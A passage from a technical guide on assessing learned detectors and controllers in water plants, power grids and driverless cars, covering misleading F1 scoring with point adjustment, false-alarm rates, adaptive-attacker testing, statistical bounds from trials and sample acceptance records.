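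The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator better than their detection rates, although about 22% of pairs swapped places. A simulator therefore seems useful for choosing which detectors to test further, but not for accepting one.

Timing tests need real controllers to be meaningful. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. But the delay measured on a virtual controller running on a fast workstation is a poor guide to the delay on a ten-year-old controller in a pumping station.

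When the model runs without authority, another controller operates the plant. If the dosing model's output is 2.0 milligrams per litre and the plant doses 2.4, staff can calculate the chlorine residual that a dose of 2.0 would have left. This calculation works for a single dose but less well over a whole day, because the model's doses would have changed its later readings.

For limited operation, the engineer can choose limits that make even the worst permitted command harmless. At the waterworks, a dose of 2.3 milligrams per litre was enough even after heavy rain, so a model restricted to doses between 2.3 and 3.0 can't under-dose the water in that weather. Staff can widen the range once they have seen how the model behaves.

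### Why a high score can mean little

Researchers usually report the F1 score, as Ozbek and colleagues did. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacked readings that are caught). Many researchers first apply point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them.

Point adjustment gives a detector full credit for flagging any one reading during an attack, on the reasoning that one alarm is enough to make an operator act, but that alarm may come too late. Suppose an attack on a tank's level gauge causes an overflow after 30 minutes, and the detector flags one reading in the 29th minute. The detector gets full credit, but the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close, so the tank still overflows.

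Point adjustment also gives random guessing a high score. Suppose a detector ignores the readings and flags one in 500 at random. In a day with one reading a second and one 30-minute attack, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the 1,800 attacked readings. It also flags about 169 normal ones. If it flags any attacked reading, its precision after point adjustment is 1,800/1,969 = 0.91, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.96. Without point adjustment, its F1 score is about 0.004.

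Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that this happens on real benchmarks. They compared random scores with seven trained detectors on recordings from the water testbeds SWaT and WADI.

| F1 score | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with point adjustment | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Best trained detector, with point adjustment | 0.935 | 0.855 |
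| Random, without it | 0.216 | 0.109 |
| Best trained detector, without it | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Scoring detectors without point adjustment solves only part of the problem. Scored this way, an untrained network with random weights reached 0.789 on SWaT, and only two of the seven trained detectors did better. A supplier should therefore report how much its detector outperforms an untrained one.

Point adjustment can make a poor detector look good. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a detector called DAGMM scored 0.85 on SWaT with point adjustment and 0.22 without it. A detector that flags every reading also scores 0.22, and DAGMM flagged almost every reading at the setting that gave this score.

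Researchers have since proposed stricter scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) found that random detectors rarely do well on them in a single run, but that some of the scores become unreliable when a researcher runs a detector several times and reports only the best result. One of these, affiliation F1, gives credit for alarms close in time to an attack or fault. On 250 recordings, a single random run came within 10% of the best real detector in 11% of cases, the best of ten runs in 60%, and the best of 41 runs in 98%. For scores based on the area under the precision-recall curve, the share was only 8% even with 41 runs. An assessor should therefore ask how many runs the supplier made.

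F1 also gives long attacks too much weight, as *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) warns. Suppose a test contains one five-hour attack and nine one-minute attacks. A detector that catches only the long one finds 300 of the 309 attacked minutes, a recall of 97%, but misses nine of the ten attacks, and even a one-minute attack could burst a water main.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, warns that a detector's test score can be misleading if researchers choose the alarm threshold after seeing the test data. A plant has to set its threshold before an attack. Improving the model may not help, since *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found that a detector can get better at ranking attacked readings above normal ones without raising more reliable alarms.

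### Measuring delay, harm and false alarms

Operators need to know how long the defence takes to detect an attack, how much harm the attack does before the defence stops it, and how many false alarms the defence raises a day. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* found that researchers rarely report detection delay or false alarms per unit of time. They often omit computing time too. None of the SWaT studies that Joshi and colleagues compared with their own included runtime measurements, so readers can't tell whether those detectors would run on a plant's controller.

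The same detection time can lead to different amounts of harm. Suppose a detector takes 10 minutes to notice a frozen level gauge, and the valve takes another 5 minutes to close. At its usual rate of 0.8 metres an hour, the water rises 20 centimetres in that time, half the distance to the rim. If the town also stops drawing water, the level rises 50 centimetres and the tank overflows. The requirement should therefore limit the harm. Urbina and colleagues measured harm by how far an undetected attack could push a process.

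If a supplier insists on a single score, the form of point adjustment described in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) is less misleading than the standard one. It credits a detection only if it comes within a fixed number of readings from the start of the anomaly. In the worst case, the tank's inlet valve has to start closing within 7 minutes, so with one reading a second, only alarms within the first 420 readings should count.

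For power grids, Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, recommend reporting attacks detected, false alarms and average time to detection. They tested five detectors on a small simulated grid:

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 18 | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo (learned model of the whole process) | 15 | 94 | 76 s |
| SIMPLE (checks ranges and rates of change) | 16 | 33 | 81 s |
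| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 7 | 10 | 150 s |
| PASAD (checks for drift from past behaviour) | 0 | 1 | None |
| Invariant (learned rules) | 0 | 1 | None |

The number of false alarms and the average time to detection can both mislead. PASAD and Invariant have only one false alarm each because their alarms sounded continuously for most of the test, so an assessor should also record how long alarms last. The average time to detection leaves out missed attacks, so a detector can improve its average by missing attacks that are hard to detect.

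The test lasted 12 hours but simulated a week of electricity demand. GeCo's 94 false alarms therefore amount to about 13 a day if they depend on changes in demand, or 188 a day if they depend on the number of messages.

These results are also better than an operator could expect. Wagner and colleagues first removed measurements that had changed substantially between training and testing, mostly because of switching and maintenance. They acknowledge that this isn't feasible on a real grid, where any measurement may eventually change. Even after this filtering, ordinary events such as switching caused all of SIMPLE's false alarms and 30 of GeCo's.

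Suppliers often quote a false-positive rate, the share of normal readings that the detector flags. Operators can convert it:

false alarms per day = decisions per day × false-positive rate

The same rate of 0.1% gives very different numbers of alarms in different systems.

| System | Decisions per day | False alarms per day at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plant monitor, every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 |
| Tank controller, every second | 86,400 | 86 |
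| Car camera, 20 frames a second | 1,728,000 | 1,728 |
| Relay, 4,800 samples a second | 414,720,000 | 414,720 |

An operator may notice fewer interruptions than this, because consecutive false positives can merge into one alarm. But even a tenth of 86 alarms a day would be a lot for the tank. CISA advises comparing false positives with how often real events happen. If the tank's detector makes one decision a second and a real attack comes once a year, there are about 31,500 false alarms for each true one. Reducing false alarms to one a week would require a false positive rate of about 0.00017%.

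### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A test with a fixed list of attacks shows how the defence handles those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and look for an attack that isn't on the list. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing learned models, states that resistance to attacks that ignore the defence is necessary but not sufficient, and that there is no justification for assuming attackers are unaware of the defence.

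*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the testers have to design a new attack.

A defence can pass its developers' tests and still fail against a different attack. The best-documented examples come from research on classifiers, mostly for images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had recently been published at leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

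Defences for physical systems have an advantage over those for image classifiers, because physical laws restrict what an attacker can do. Even so, the four standard methods Chen and colleagues tried on grid detectors caught none of the attacks by someone who knew the network and satisfied the power-flow equations. Blakely measured detection rates only on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detectors, and says the rates don't estimate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

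A utility should give testers its thresholds even if it keeps them secret from others. Secrecy makes an attack harder, and there is no reason to publish the thresholds, but contractors, former employees and the supplier may know them, and an intruder who can watch the plant's alarms may be able to work them out. If a defence depends on a secret, such as grid settings that change every hour, the testers should get everything except the current secret, and a separate test should check how long an intruder needs to learn it.

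The testers should be independent of the developers, who have little incentive to break their own work. They should also work on a simulated plant or test equipment, because a successful attack on a real plant could cause an accident.

Reporting each attack's success rate separately can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose testers try three attacks from the same 100 starting conditions, and each makes a tank overflow in 20 of them. If no two attacks succeed from the same condition, the tank is vulnerable in 60 of the 100, although no single attack succeeds more than 20% of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends using the strongest attack for each case. For a plant, the worst harm any attack caused matters even more.

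### How much testing can prove

Suppose a defence fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
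|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the test needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim. If the developers fix the fault, they have to start counting trials again from zero.

The same rule applies to hours of operation, so showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes about three million hours. One plant would need centuries, but a fleet of 2,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would need only 100 days. Every car would have to keep the same software for those 100 days. If they all drove through one dry summer, the test would also provide very little evidence of how they perform in snow.

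Trials are often less independent than they look. The 1,800 readings taken during a 30-minute attack count as one trial, and 3,000 simulations of the same storm that differ only in sensor noise also count as roughly one. Simulations can run much faster than real time, but three million simulated hours put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the simulated system.

The 3/n bound is much less useful against an attacker, because it applies to the average failure probability under conditions like those in the test. Suppose one combination of readings in a million makes the tank overflow. In 3,000 random trials, testers have a 99.7% chance of missing it. They would then correctly report a failure probability below 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that combination can use it every time.

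A proof holds for every input in the verified region, including any that an attacker chooses. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts such proofs with testing and simulation, which give no formal guarantees, and with statistical verification, which gives only probabilistic ones. Engineers still need tests to check the proof's assumptions, such as the diameter of a pipe.

Layered defences help because engineers can test each layer separately. The waterworks accepts one missed under-dosing in 500 years, and showing directly that the plant meets this limit would take 1,500 years of observation. Engineers can instead show that the model under-doses less than once a year and that the cut-off fails less than 0.2% of the time. The first takes three years without an under-dosing, and the second takes 1,500 successful trials. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. At 13 minutes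 each, the trials take about two weeks of continuous testing. In practice, that many trials would probably wear out the valve, so engineers would use failure records for similar parts instead.

This works only if the layers fail independently, which an attacker will try to prevent. Testers should therefore look for one point of access from which an attacker could defeat two layers, such as a maintenance laptop that can change both the model and the cut-off's threshold. The layers should also measure different things. One of Blakely's detectors looked for sudden changes and ranked a sensor stuck at an extreme value as less suspicious than a normal one, because a stuck sensor never changes. A second detector of sudden changes would also have missed it, but a detector that looked at the values themselves identified it perfectly.

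### Three acceptance records

An acceptance record lists what the assessor measured, how, and what would have led to rejection. The operator should agree the grounds for rejection before testing starts, because it is tempting to relax a limit once a nearly finished system has missed it. A missing measurement should count as a failure.

The records below use limits from the earlier examples, but a real site would need to set its own limits. The trial lengths follow from the 3/n rule.

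In the grid record, a neural network and a conventional relay can each trip a line's breaker. The whole response may take 75 milliseconds.

| Requirement | Measure | Test | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in time | Slowest time from the fault until the breaker interrupts the current | 3,000 varied faults on real relay hardware connected to a simulated grid, with the processor busy | Any response takes over 75 ms, or the supplier provides only average computing times |
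| Check plausibility | Wrong trips | Informed testers falsify every reading within the agreed access on a simulated grid. The network then runs without authority on 36 lines for a month, including planned switching | False readings trip a healthy line, or the network would have tripped one during the month |
| Fail acceptably | Time to clear a fault without the network, and power lost when many relays misread the same disturbance | Testers stop and delay the network during simulated faults, then feed one distorted voltage to all the relays | The conventional relay takes over 75 ms, or the relays disconnect more power than the grid has in reserve |

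A month of testing on 36 lines is equivalent to three years on one line. If no wrong trips occur, the utility can be 95% confident that each line will have less than one wrong trip a year, provided the lines are similar and the month was typical. The Georgia Tech networks would fail the time requirement, because even the fastest needed about 69 milliseconds before the breaker began to move.

The water record covers the learned dosing model and its separate cut-off.

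| Requirement | Measure | Test | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in time | Longest time from the start of under-dosing until the outlet closes | Staff send under-dosed water through the plant to waste and time the cut-off. A tracer dye shows how fast water crosses the tank | The outlet takes over 13 minutes to close, or the fastest tenth of the water crosses in under 21 |
| Check plausibility | Lowest chlorine residual that leaves the site, and false closures | Informed testers control all the model's readings and commands in simulation and look for a path to the real cut-off. The cut-off then runs for three months with its valve disconnected | Water with a residual below 0.5 mg/L leaves the site, testers can change the cut-off's threshold, or it would have closed the outlet wrongly |
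| Fail acceptably | Chlorine residual and stored water during the fallback | Staff cut the power to the model, analyser and relay in turn, and run the plant on a fixed dose for a day | The outlet stays open when the cut-off has no power, or the reservoir would empty before staff could restore the supply |

Three months without a false closure give 95% confidence that false closures will average less than one a month. The cut-off can't close the outlet during those months, so the plant needs another safeguard, such as a person who checks the chlorine.

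The vehicle record is for a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis. The time limit is based on a car travelling at 108 km/h towards a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead on a dry road.

| Requirement | Measure | Test | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in time | Slowest time from light reaching the camera until the brakes take effect | 3,000 varied scenes on the car's own computer, including crowded ones and ones designed to slow it down, then braking tests on a track | Any response takes over 0.8 seconds, or the tests leave out the brakes |
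| Check plausibility | Distance left when the car stops, and false emergency braking | Informed testers place misleading objects on a track at different distances and in different light. The software then runs for 3,000 hours without authority while people drive | The car hits an obstacle in any agreed test, or would have braked hard for nothing |
| Fail acceptably | Longest time that a car blocks a junction or emergency route | A simulation puts all 1,000 cars into fallback within ten minutes, half of them without contact, while real assistants answer the requests. Testers also cut the computer's power on a track | Any car blocks a route for over two minutes, or moves after a collision before someone has checked around it |

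The plausibility test is the weakest part of the vehicle record because testers can't list every object that might appear beside a road, whereas they can list the readings that an intruder in a waterworks could falsify. A pass shows only that the car handled the objects the testers thought of, so the company also needs to report near misses in service and add them to the next test.
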